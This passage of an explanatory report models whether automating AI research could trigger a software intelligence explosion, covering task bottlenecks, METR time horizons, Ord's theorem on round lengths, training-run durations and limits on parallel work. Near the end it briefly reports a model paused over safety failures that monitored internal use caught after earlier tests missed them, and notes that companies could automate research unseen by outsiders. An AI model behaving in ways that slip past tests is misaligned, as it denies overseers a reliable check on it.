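Economists call this the Baumol effect, which William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in some industries, the slower ones come to make up more of the economy. Farming became much more productive, for example, and its share of output shrank. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, new ideas require many different tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. If AI takes over a fixed share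 of the tasks, the tasks left to people eventually limit the rate of progress, however productive the AI becomes. They suggest computing as a cautionary example. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

### How much a weak link costs

Suppose a company has L researchers and unlimited AI labour for a share α of its research tasks, and moves all its researchers to the rest. In a version of this model by Tadepalli, the most research it can produce is

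Ceiling = L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It plays the same role as the elasticity between labour and compute in the previous section. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what the researchers could do without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

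At an elasticity (σ) of zero, automating nine-tenths of the work gives at most a tenfold gain, as in Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. At higher elasticities, this limit is much less restrictive. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of the whole economy, while *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for American industry.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in tasks worth a third of the economy would raise total output by less than 20 percent. The table shows larger gains partly because it assumes the company reassigns its researchers to the tasks that AI can't do, while Jones and Tonetti keep the amount of work on all other tasks fixed.

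Progress also rises less than research effort when researchers duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden assume a λ of 0.3 for fixed chips. At that value, a 27-fold rise in effort makes progress about 2.7 times as fast, and a 370-fold rise makes it about six times as fast. A company stuck at 90 percent automation could still get a large one-off speed-up.

For progress to keep accelerating, the share of research tasks done by people has to keep shrinking. Aghion and colleagues consider a case in which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The same number of researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and progress can continue at a steady exponential rate even if their number never grows. Progress doesn't explode in this case because the model assumes a rate of automation that doesn't depend on how good AI gets. If better AI also sped up automation,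 the outcome could be different.

### Two requirements

In Tadepalli's model, automation depends on the quality of the software. Better software raises both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks). The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the explosion in this model doesn't require full automation.

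Under these definitions, which differ from everyday usage, an AI system that starts writing better code at the same cost has gained efficiency rather than capability, because it could already do the task. Tadepalli separates the two because the standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. In the new model, no number of AI systems can do a task beyond their capability, but more systems can still make up for lower quality on a task they can do.

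Two equations connect these quantities to software quality, A:

1−α = A^(−μ)

X = cZ × A^η

X is the AI workforce, measured as the equivalent number of human researchers. Z is the fixed stock of compute that runs it, and c is a constant. μ is 1 if doubling A halves the human share of tasks, and η is 1 if doubling A doubles the AI workforce.

Research effort, R, can't exceed the combined workforce of people and AI, L + X, or the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. As software improves, the workforce eventually grows in proportion to A^η and the ceiling in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort then grows at the slower of these two rates.

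In the growth equation used earlier, the growth rate of software is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. It therefore keeps rising only if both λη and λμ/(1−σ) are greater than β. Dividing by β gives the two requirements:

r_E = λη ÷ β > 1

r_C = λμ ÷ ((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency requirement, r_E, is the familiar test of returns to research, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability requirement, r_C, is new and compares how fast AI takes over human tasks with how fast ideas get harder to find.

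Research can be limited both by the tasks AI can't do and by the compute available to run it. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61. However efficient the AI becomes, the company can never do more research than about 370,000 people could. Now suppose AI can do 99 percent of the tasks, but the company has only enough compute for the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers. Its total workforce is then equivalent to 2,000 people, so its research can at most double.

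If AI systems become more capable but no more efficient, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues found a similar dilution in the wider economy, but there firms can respond by investing in more machines. With a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce can grow only through greater efficiency.

### Turning time horizons into a rate of automation

As before, growth rates can replace the unknown exponents. For efficiency, this gives the r_E of 1.07 reported earlier. The equivalent formula for capability is

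r_C = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1−σ) × growth rate of research labour)

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own work but has released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates the rate of automation from METR's time horizons.

METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Since 2023 this length, called the system's time horizon, has doubled every 131 days, which is growth of about 6.9-fold a year (1.93 in natural logarithms). Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. The automated share of research is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

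Finding that share requires a distribution of task lengths. Tadepalli uses 96 of METR's tasks that people completed under timed conditions, and assumes that tasks longer than four hours follow a Pareto distribution. The share of hours in tasks longer than T is then proportional to T^(−k), so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. The best fit is k = 1.31, which means each doubling leaves 2^(−1.31), or about 40 percent, of the remaining work to people.

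Larger training runs caused part of the growth in time horizons, and a software explosion would have to do without them. Tadepalli credits software with 46 percent of the growth. The human share of research then shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16, which means that it falls by about 69 percent a year. With a σ of 0.61 and the same staff growth as in r_E (0.86 in natural logarithms),

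r_C = 1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. At this rate, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the human ceiling about 11-fold. Research effort itself rises much less, because the AI workforce has to grow before it can fill the extra room.

### Both requirements hold in about half of the simulations

All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from ranges based on published estimates.

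| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (r_E) | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability (r_C) | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below its baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their baselines than above them. For instance, σ ranges from 0 to 0.83, so its typical value is about 0.42 rather than the baseline of 0.61.

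In the last row, the median of the lower value is 0.99 even though both medians are above 1, because different draws fall short on different requirements. For example, suppose r_E is 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 in three draws, while r_C is 3, 2 and 0.8. The medians are 1.1 and 2, but the lower values are 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, and their median is 0.9. The median of either requirement alone therefore hides some of the failures. In the full simulation, only the capability requirement is met in 37 percent of draws, only the efficiency requirement in 7 percent, and neither in another 7 percent.

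If the two requirements were independent, both would hold in about 48 percent of draws (56 percent of 85 percent). The actual figure is slightly higher because both formulas divide by the growth of research labour, so slow labour growth in a draw raises both r_E and r_C.

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently. This is questionable, because the same advances in software may make AI both cheaper to run and able to do longer tasks. But this can't change the joint result very much. If efficiency passes in 56 percent of draws and capability in 85 percent, both must pass in 41 to 56 percent, however closely the two are linked. Links between inputs could matter more if they changed either of those percentages. For example, rapid hiring may have caused some of the efficiency progress, in which case high values of hiring and efficiency progress would tend to occur together and r_E would vary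 less.

The 49 percent is the share of draws that pass, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software explosion. The share depends on the width and centre chosen for each range. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, when people did most of the research and computing power was growing.

Tadepalli's test also differs from the definition of an intelligence explosion used here. A draw passes if progress would keep accelerating with no limit on how much software could improve. A draw can therefore pass with an r so close to 1 that software would reach its ceiling before progress sped up much, and one that fails could still include a large temporary speed-up.

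### Are METR's tasks like AI research?

The capability estimate relies on a small number of long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's collection includes 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours, but people have completed only five of those under timed conditions.

The fit is also sensitive to where the tail begins. When Tadepalli includes tasks longer than two hours, k falls from 1.31 to 0.73, and when tasks longer than one hour are included, it falls to 0.52. If task lengths followed a single Pareto curve over this range, the three values should be similar.

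Another check on the fit is what it implies about longer projects. In METR's data, 74 percent of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. Extending the fitted curve from there puts less than 4 percent of research hours in tasks that take more than a 40-hour week. With a k of 0.52, the same calculation gives about 22 percent. The lower figure seems surprisingly small for research, although the share depends on how finely a project is divided into tasks. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and paying people to spend months on each would have been expensive, so the shortage of very long tasks is probably weak evidence of how researchers spend their time.

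Two other datasets give k values of 1.34 and 1.87, but neither is conclusive. The value of 1.34 comes from occupations very different from AI research. The value of 1.87 comes from programmers whom METR had asked to contribute tasks that take two hours or less, which would make long tasks look rarer than they are.

METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and require little knowledge of the surrounding project. On METR's 16-point scale of messiness, the tasks average 3.2 and none scores above 8. AI may therefore take longer to automate real research than its time horizon suggests. Chan and colleagues cite software engineering research in which success on a benchmark did not always raise productivity.

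The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI system. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend in time horizons to tasks of several months by mid-2028, but they note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An AI system could handle a week of routine programming and still be unable to make a decision that takes an expert ten minutes.

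Requiring AI to succeed more than half the time before counting a task as automated would affect r_C less than one might expect, because r_C depends on how fast the horizon grows. Tadepalli points out that the horizon for 80 percent success has doubled at the same rate as the one for 50 percent.

The estimate of 3.45 leaves room for error. With the lowest k, 0.52, r_C is still about 1.4. If time horizons double every 196 days, the slower rate measured over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, it is about 2.3. Even if σ is zero, so that no task can make up for another, it is about 1.3. But the lowest k and the slower growth in horizons together give an r_C of about 0.9, which is too low to meet the condition.

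### Tasks that AI never learns to do

A more basic assumption is that μ stays constant, so that each doubling of software quality removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. This assumption might hold until AI can do 95 percent of research, and then fail. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of work that might remain. Computers calculate extremely quickly, but people still decide what to calculate and which hypotheses to test.

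We can't tell from past automation whether such tasks will remain. Jones and Tonetti simulate the American economy with three possible outcomes: AI and other machines eventually take over every task, people keep about 3 percent of the tasks for good, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When machines improve at their historical rate, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls back to a low rate in the second. If machines improved as quickly as those in the computer industry, the paths would diverge within a few decades.

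AI research could move much faster than the whole economy, but it faces the same difficulty. Even if automation has proceeded steadily so far, some research tasks may always need humans, in which case r_C would eventually fall to zero.

This would rule out endless acceleration, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If people always had to do 3 percent of research tasks, the ceiling on research effort would be about 150 times what they could do alone with a σ of 0.3, or about 8,000 times with a σ of 0.61. With a λ of 0.3, software progress could then be about 4.5 to 15 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. At the upper end, the company would make more than a year of progress in a month if it had enough AI labour to get close to the ceiling.

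Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also conclude, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Their model covers several industries and includes investment, so it supports the general mechanism more than any particular forecast for software alone. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

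### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run AI researchers. It leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or for training new models could slow progress even when r_E and r_C are both well above 1. This omission pushes up the share of draws that pass.

Another omission in Tadepalli's model works in the opposite direction. In the model, an AI system that became far better than any person at choosing research directions would only be more efficient at that one task. In reality, better choices could make every other part of the research more productive. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on this kind of superhuman judgement.

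The model also assumes that the exponent for efficiency, η, stays constant, so the earlier doubts about applying past growth rates to a fixed stock of chips apply here too.

### Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency

Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of Tadepalli's draws. To see which inputs matter most, Tadepalli calculates how much of the variation between passing and failing would disappear, on average, if we knew one input's exact value.

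| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 | 45% |
| Growth in research labour | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 | 11% |
| Task-length index (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 46% | 31% to 71% | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 | Under 1% |

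Knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 percent of the uncertainty. The remaining 31 percent depends on how efficiency interacts with them. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress pass, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

Even this probably understates the uncertainty about efficiency. Tadepalli's four sources, converted to natural logarithms, give efficiency growth rates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year. The simulation averages the four rates and the margins of error within each source but leaves out the disagreement between sources, so the lowest estimate, 0.09, falls far outside its range of 0.42 to 2.02.

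The outlier counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, which amounted to a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. It would give an r_E of about 0.1, which almost certainly understates the value relevant to a software explosion, because a company could still use methods that work best in large training runs on the chips it already has. The estimate of 1.17, which Tadepalli considers the closest to the right quantity, gives an r_E of 1.36, but it relies on the short record of running costs described earlier.

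The growth of research labour is similarly uncertain. Tadepalli measures it by hiring at leading companies since late 2022, but three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade before. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year. If that rate were the right measure of growth in the effort behind the same efficiency gains, r_E would be about 4.4.

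## How short can one round of improvement become?

Even if the returns to research are as high as 4.4, a discovery speeds up research only once a better AI system is doing the work. The growth equation assumes that this happens immediately, because it ties the pace of research at each moment to the quality of the software at that moment. In practice, a company that discovered a better training method would first have to train a new model with it, and the old model would continue the research in the meantime.

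### Growth in steps

Ord treats progress as a series of separate rounds, with capability staying the same during each round and jumping at the end. Feedback between a microphone and a speaker builds up this way. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but steps in AI research can last months.

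Suppose a system's capability, A, starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A² a year. If gains take effect immediately, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If they take effect only once a year, A is 2 at that point. Over the next four years it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, so it grows extremely fast but always remains finite.

Now suppose gains take effect ten times a year. A is only about 6 at the end of the first year, but it is above 16,000 six months later and above 26 million five weeks after that. Short rounds keep A finite at every date, but they hardly delay the explosion.

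In the growth equation with full automation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on some date, but this isn't true of every equation. Ord shows that if A rises at a rate of A × log A, its logarithm grows exponentially and A never reaches infinity. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way in continuous time, but when rounds have a fixed length, any process that grows faster than exponentially never reaches infinity.

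A fixed delay in each round of improvement, however short, would rule out the singularity that some forecasts end in, though not necessarily the rapid growth before it. In one such forecast, a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

### Ord's theorem

Let T₁ be the generation time of the first round, T₂ that of the next, and so on, and let Aₙ be the system's capability after n rounds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

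- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- Aₙ grows without bound.

Capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. If the total is infinite, only a finite number of rounds can end before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, no number of rounds can take it to infinity. When both conditions hold, capability passes any given number in some round. Every round ends before the date given by the total, so capability passes every finite level by then.

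Generation times can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity. If round n takes 1/n years, the total is

1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …

Each bracket adds up to more than 1/2, and there are infinitely many brackets, so the total grows past any number. But if each round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take only twice as long as the first.

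Ord shows how sharp the boundary is by comparing two processes. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A, and round n takes 1/n of some unit of time. In the second, round n adds just 1/n to A but takes very slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of the unit. Only the second process reaches infinity in finite time, even though its gains are far smaller.

Whether a process eventually reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows, though. Suppose the unit of time is a month and both processes start at 1. The process with enormous gains never reaches infinity, but after four rounds, or about two months, it has reached a 620-digit number. The other takes nearly ten months to add 10 and more than eight years to reach infinity. The first process is therefore the greater concern for anyone worried about years of progress arriving within months.

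The theorem also avoids much of Chalmers's difficulty about scales. The same growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and slower on another. But if a quantity reaches infinity on a given date, so does its logarithm.

### Solomonoff's loop, with and without a floor

Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a simple model from 1985 in which progress accelerates only because each round is shorter than the last. AI systems take over the research on making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

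The table compares this loop with one in which no round can take less than three months.

| Round | Speed at the end | Finished, no floor (months) | Finished, 3-month floor (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 times | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 times | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 times | 47.25 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 47.95 | 63 |

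The loop accelerates identically with or without the floor for almost four years. At four years, when the loop without a floor reaches infinity, the loop with a floor has made computers 32 times as fast. Their speed then doubles every three months, a 16-fold gain each year. The tenth doubling comes after five and a quarter years, compared with 20 years if every doubling had taken as long as the first.

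Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that the speed doesn't have to double each time for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite, for the same reason as in the 1/n series above.

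Software could behave like this if each AI system sped up the training of its successor. Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point, which would end the singular growth early.

### What a floor still allows

Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth depends on how much each one adds to capability. In the table, capability starts at 1 and every round takes three months.

| Gain in each round | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Kind of growth |
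|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | Linear |
| Double | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | Exponential |
| Multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on | 1,024 | 69 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Super-exponential |

None of these reaches infinity, but the process in the last row would hit a ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away within 27 months.

Gains per round can rise because a larger workforce finds more in the same three months. Suppose r is 2 in the growth equation (with λ at 1 and β at 0.5), the workforce grows only at the end of each round, and the first round doubles software quality. The next four rounds then multiply quality by about 2.5, 3.7, 7.8 and 36 in turn. The three-month floor doesn't change the threshold either, because gains per round rise if and only if r is above 1.

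Real research isn't divided into separate rounds, since people and AI systems keep working while a new model trains. Ord shows that the main result still holds. If research at any moment depends on software from, say, three months earlier, growth can still be super-exponential, but it can't be singular, meaning it can't reach infinity in a finite time. Progress over the next three months depends on software that already exists, and that software is finite.

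### The phases of an explosion

Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would bring the same proportional gain, and describes how an explosion might then unfold. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential for a time. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. It finally levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

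On these assumptions, the overall speed-up is the old length of a round divided by the new one. Cutting rounds from a year to three months would make progress four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would need rounds of about five weeks.

Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if progress accelerated no further, because each year would then bring as much progress as a decade would have otherwise.

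Early data might not show how growth would continue. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Someone who knew only the usual growth equation might conclude that capability would eventually become infinite. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would be about 310 times higher after one year and 80 million times higher after two, and would never become infinite.

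Both conditions in the theorem concern the whole future of the process, so no finite record can prove or disprove that they hold. Data on how quickly rounds are getting shorter would still be useful evidence. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Which delay sets the floor?

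Improvements to AI take very different amounts of time. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning a model's scaffolding, through months for better pre-training, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought places most software improvements between days and months. The slowest are designing algorithms for new hardware and collecting training data that requires physical experiments.

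A very fast loop soon runs out of things to improve. An AI system might repeatedly rewrite its own scaffolding in minutes, but Ord doubts that this would improve it much while the underlying model stayed the same.

Forethought is more optimistic about the slow steps. It argues that companies would automate the fastest loops first, that the resulting progress would help shorten the others, and that the slowest steps account for little of today's progress. The last claim seems right for physical experiments. But training new models is both slow and one of the main sources of progress, so it is the step most likely to limit how short a round can become, even before people add time for reviews.

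Forethought suggests a theoretical limit of about one doubling of effective compute per day, roughly 100 times the rate in recent years. Companies can implement and test some improvements to an existing model within a day. Once those run out, the pace depends on how long it takes to train a new model. If training took three months, each new model would have to be 90 doublings better than the last to keep pace. That is about 27 orders of magnitude, more than twice the distance to Forethought's estimated software ceiling, so sustained daily doublings would need training runs that last days.

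### Training runs have been getting longer

Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five that had used the most computation when it came out. Their training time grew by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, Forethought's March 2025 estimate of three months would have become about five months by autumn 2026.

Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that leading companies will reach this length around 2027. A company that starts a run earlier gets more computing time before a given release date, but it has to use older algorithms and chips. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, the best trade-off is

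Longest useful run = 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The recent trend reflects which run lengths are worthwhile while software improves at its present speed, so it is weak evidence of how short a run could be. By the same reasoning, with a fixed stock of chips, the longest useful run is about 1.4 times the doubling time of software. If software doubled every 35 days, a company would gain nothing by training for more than about 50 days, because the methods it started with would be too far out of date. If software doubled every week, the limit would be about ten days. Faster progress would therefore give companies a strong reason to shorten their runs.

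### What retraining costs

A shorter training run on the same chips uses less computation, so it produces a weaker model unless training has become more efficient. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this trade-off to estimate how much the need to retrain would slow an explosion.

The calculation starts with a guess that, ignoring retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. (With λ at 1, that corresponds to an r of 1.25.) But each round consists of finding improvements and then training a model that uses them, so both parts must take half as long for the pace to double. Five doublings of software halve the time it takes to find improvements. A sixth lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time. With retraining included,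 the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

In a more extreme case, where a single doubling of software would double the pace, retraining raises the number of doublings needed to two. The faster the explosion would otherwise have been, the more retraining slows it. The calculation assumes that companies do no research while a model trains, so it exaggerates the delay.

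It also assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, so the minimum length of a round depends on how much software can improve. If one doubling in six goes towards faster training, a software gain of 12 orders of magnitude would leave 10 for capability and 2 for shorter runs, enough to cut a three-month run to about 22 hours. But if such savings run out sooner than gains in capability, as Davidson and Houlden expect, runs would stop getting shorter well before they reached 22 hours.

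Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model. It starts when the first system to automate AI research has just finished a training run of 100 or 30 days. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to further training. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | After a 100-day run | After a 30-day run |
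|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not calculated |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long after a 100-day run and about twice as long after a 30-day run. Both delays are far longer than the 20 percent in the first calculation, which assumed that companies would shorten their training runs as AI gradually took over research. In the spreadsheet, automation comes suddenly, while runs are still long. After a 100-day run, better algorithms hardly help for the first 60 days, because the new training adds little to the previous 100 days of training. Giving half of the chips to training also causes part of the delay.

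Forethought concludes that an explosion would probably take more than ten months unless companies had already cut their training runs to about a month or could improve AI a great deal without retraining. The bottom row is an exception, but it starts with software doubling about every two weeks, which Forethought treats as very extreme. If companies shortened their runs to what was useful at the new pace, as the Epoch AI reasoning suggests, most of these cases would start with runs of 30 to 100 days, and the delays would probably fall between those in the last two columns.

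None of these figures assumes a minimum training time. In the spreadsheet, training runs continuously and each unit of computation becomes more effective as algorithms improve, so the delay can shrink towards zero. With a minimum training time, the model would not reach infinity, but it could still produce most of the same gain if the minimum were only a few days. If the minimum were three months, the figures for the fastest cases would mean little, because in some of them the whole explosion would be over within one or two training runs.

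New models may also need new data, and once AI is better than any expert, it will have to produce better data than people can supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow an explosion without stopping it, because reinforcement learning can already produce superhuman-quality data. Producing the data would still add a step to each round.

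### Improving a model without retraining it

Some improvements can be used almost immediately, such as better prompts, better tools and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that the same chips can run more copies. The table's "without retraining" column represents an explosion driven entirely by such improvements.

In the analysis of post-training techniques described earlier, a single change often improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. If AI researchers found another gain this large within a month, software would improve several times as fast as it does now, but only for that month. To sustain that pace without retraining, they would have to keep finding such gains for the same model.

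Fast improvements and retraining could also work together. Each new model might make new tools and methods possible, producing a burst of quick gains and then slower progress until the next model was ready. Progress over many rounds would still depend on training time, although researchers would be more productive during each round. The speed of an explosion would depend heavily on whether each new model reliably brought another fivefold gain or whether most such gains carried over from earlier models.

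### Work that has to happen in order

A round can be long even if its training run is short, because researchers may need the results of several experiments before they know what to train. In the example with r at 2, each round brought larger gains because more researchers were working. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) starts from the objection that even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't make instant progress, and models a limit on how many can usefully work at once.

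Better tools can raise that limit. For instance, engineers with an accurate simulator of a factory's production line could test many changes at once instead of one after another.

In Trammell's model, effective research is the smaller of the research labour available and the amount that current technology lets people or AI systems use in parallel. If parallel capacity grows at least as fast as research labour, the usual results hold. If it grows somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

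The growth equation gives the same outcomes. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, r is 1.25, and each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce. If each doubling also at least doubles parallel capacity, the acceleration is unchanged. If it multiplies capacity by 1.85, progress accelerates more slowly. At a factor of about 1.74, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and below that it slows down. A fairly small difference in this factor could therefore separate a full explosion from none, and nobody has measured it for AI research.

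Trammell identifies two reasons why AI research can't be split up indefinitely. One is that experiments include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. In a training run, for example, each update changes the model that the previous update produced. More chips allow more runs side by side, but finishing one chain of steps sooner requires faster chips or some other technical advance. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, also draw attention to inherently sequential problems, in contrast to the massively parallel computation behind recent progress in machine learning.

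A company could sometimes save time by running every possible next experiment before it knows the result of the current one. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking a week, and each with two possible outcomes that determine which experiment comes next. Running every possible branch at once would cut the project from ten weeks to one, but would take 1,023 experiments instead of ten. With a fixed stock of chips, few projects could run that many at once. Good judgement about which branches to skip would help much more.

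The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers would be useful only if they could divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating them. They would have some advantages over people, since new copies could start with everything an existing one knew, without any training period, and could share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks this could allow a large jump in the number who can usefully work together when AI takes over from people. He still expects a limit, because raising the number further is a research problem.

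Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams, but at present they are much less varied.

Trammell accepts that better judgement about what to try could also speed up research. If better judgement let AI systems reach the same result with three experiments in a row instead of ten, each round would be shorter even if no more systems could work in parallel.

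A minimum length for each round and a maximum gain per round would limit how fast software can improve. If every round takes three months and can at most double the quality of the software, there can be at most four doublings a year. If software now doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, that is only one and a half times today's pace. If each round could instead bring up to a tenfold gain, the maximum would be about five times today's pace, or about 15 times if rounds also took only a month.

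Trammell proposes measuring the effect of parallel work directly. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of AI systems the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and compare how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show at what group size extra AI systems mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The fixed time matters because ideas also get harder to find over a longer project, and the experiment would have to separate that effect from the limits on working in parallel.

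## Do reviews, safety checks and outside use add unavoidable delay?

A company that has just trained a better model may not use it for research straight away, and any wait lengthens the round. A delay in releasing the model to customers postpones its effects on the rest of the economy, but does little to slow the loop if the company is already using the model for its own research.

Suppose a company starts using each new model for research on the day training ends, but releases it six months later. If the company's internal progress has sped up so that each month brings as much as a year does today, its own systems are about six years ahead of the ones it sells. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

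They also say that improved systems can return to research "almost immediately". That may be technically possible, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held systems back on safety grounds.

### When the loop needs customers

Outside use can still affect the loop, most obviously through revenue. Over several years, sales pay for more chips. In a software explosion the number of chips is fixed, so revenue matters only if the company would otherwise lose the chips it has. A company with a year's funding could go through a ten-month explosion without selling anything, but it would need customers or patient investors if the process were slower.

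Customers also supply data. AI research can do without much of it, because AI systems can change a training method and test whether it works better. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. A laboratory that used its models only internally might therefore end up with models that were excellent at AI research but much less capable in medicine.

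Real use also exposes faults, but some of that use can happen inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model that could work for long periods on open-ended tasks, after pausing its use over safety failures. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored internal use had revealed behaviour that earlier tests missed. Employees can find such problems without a public release, although they probably use a model in fewer ways than millions of customers would.

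### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

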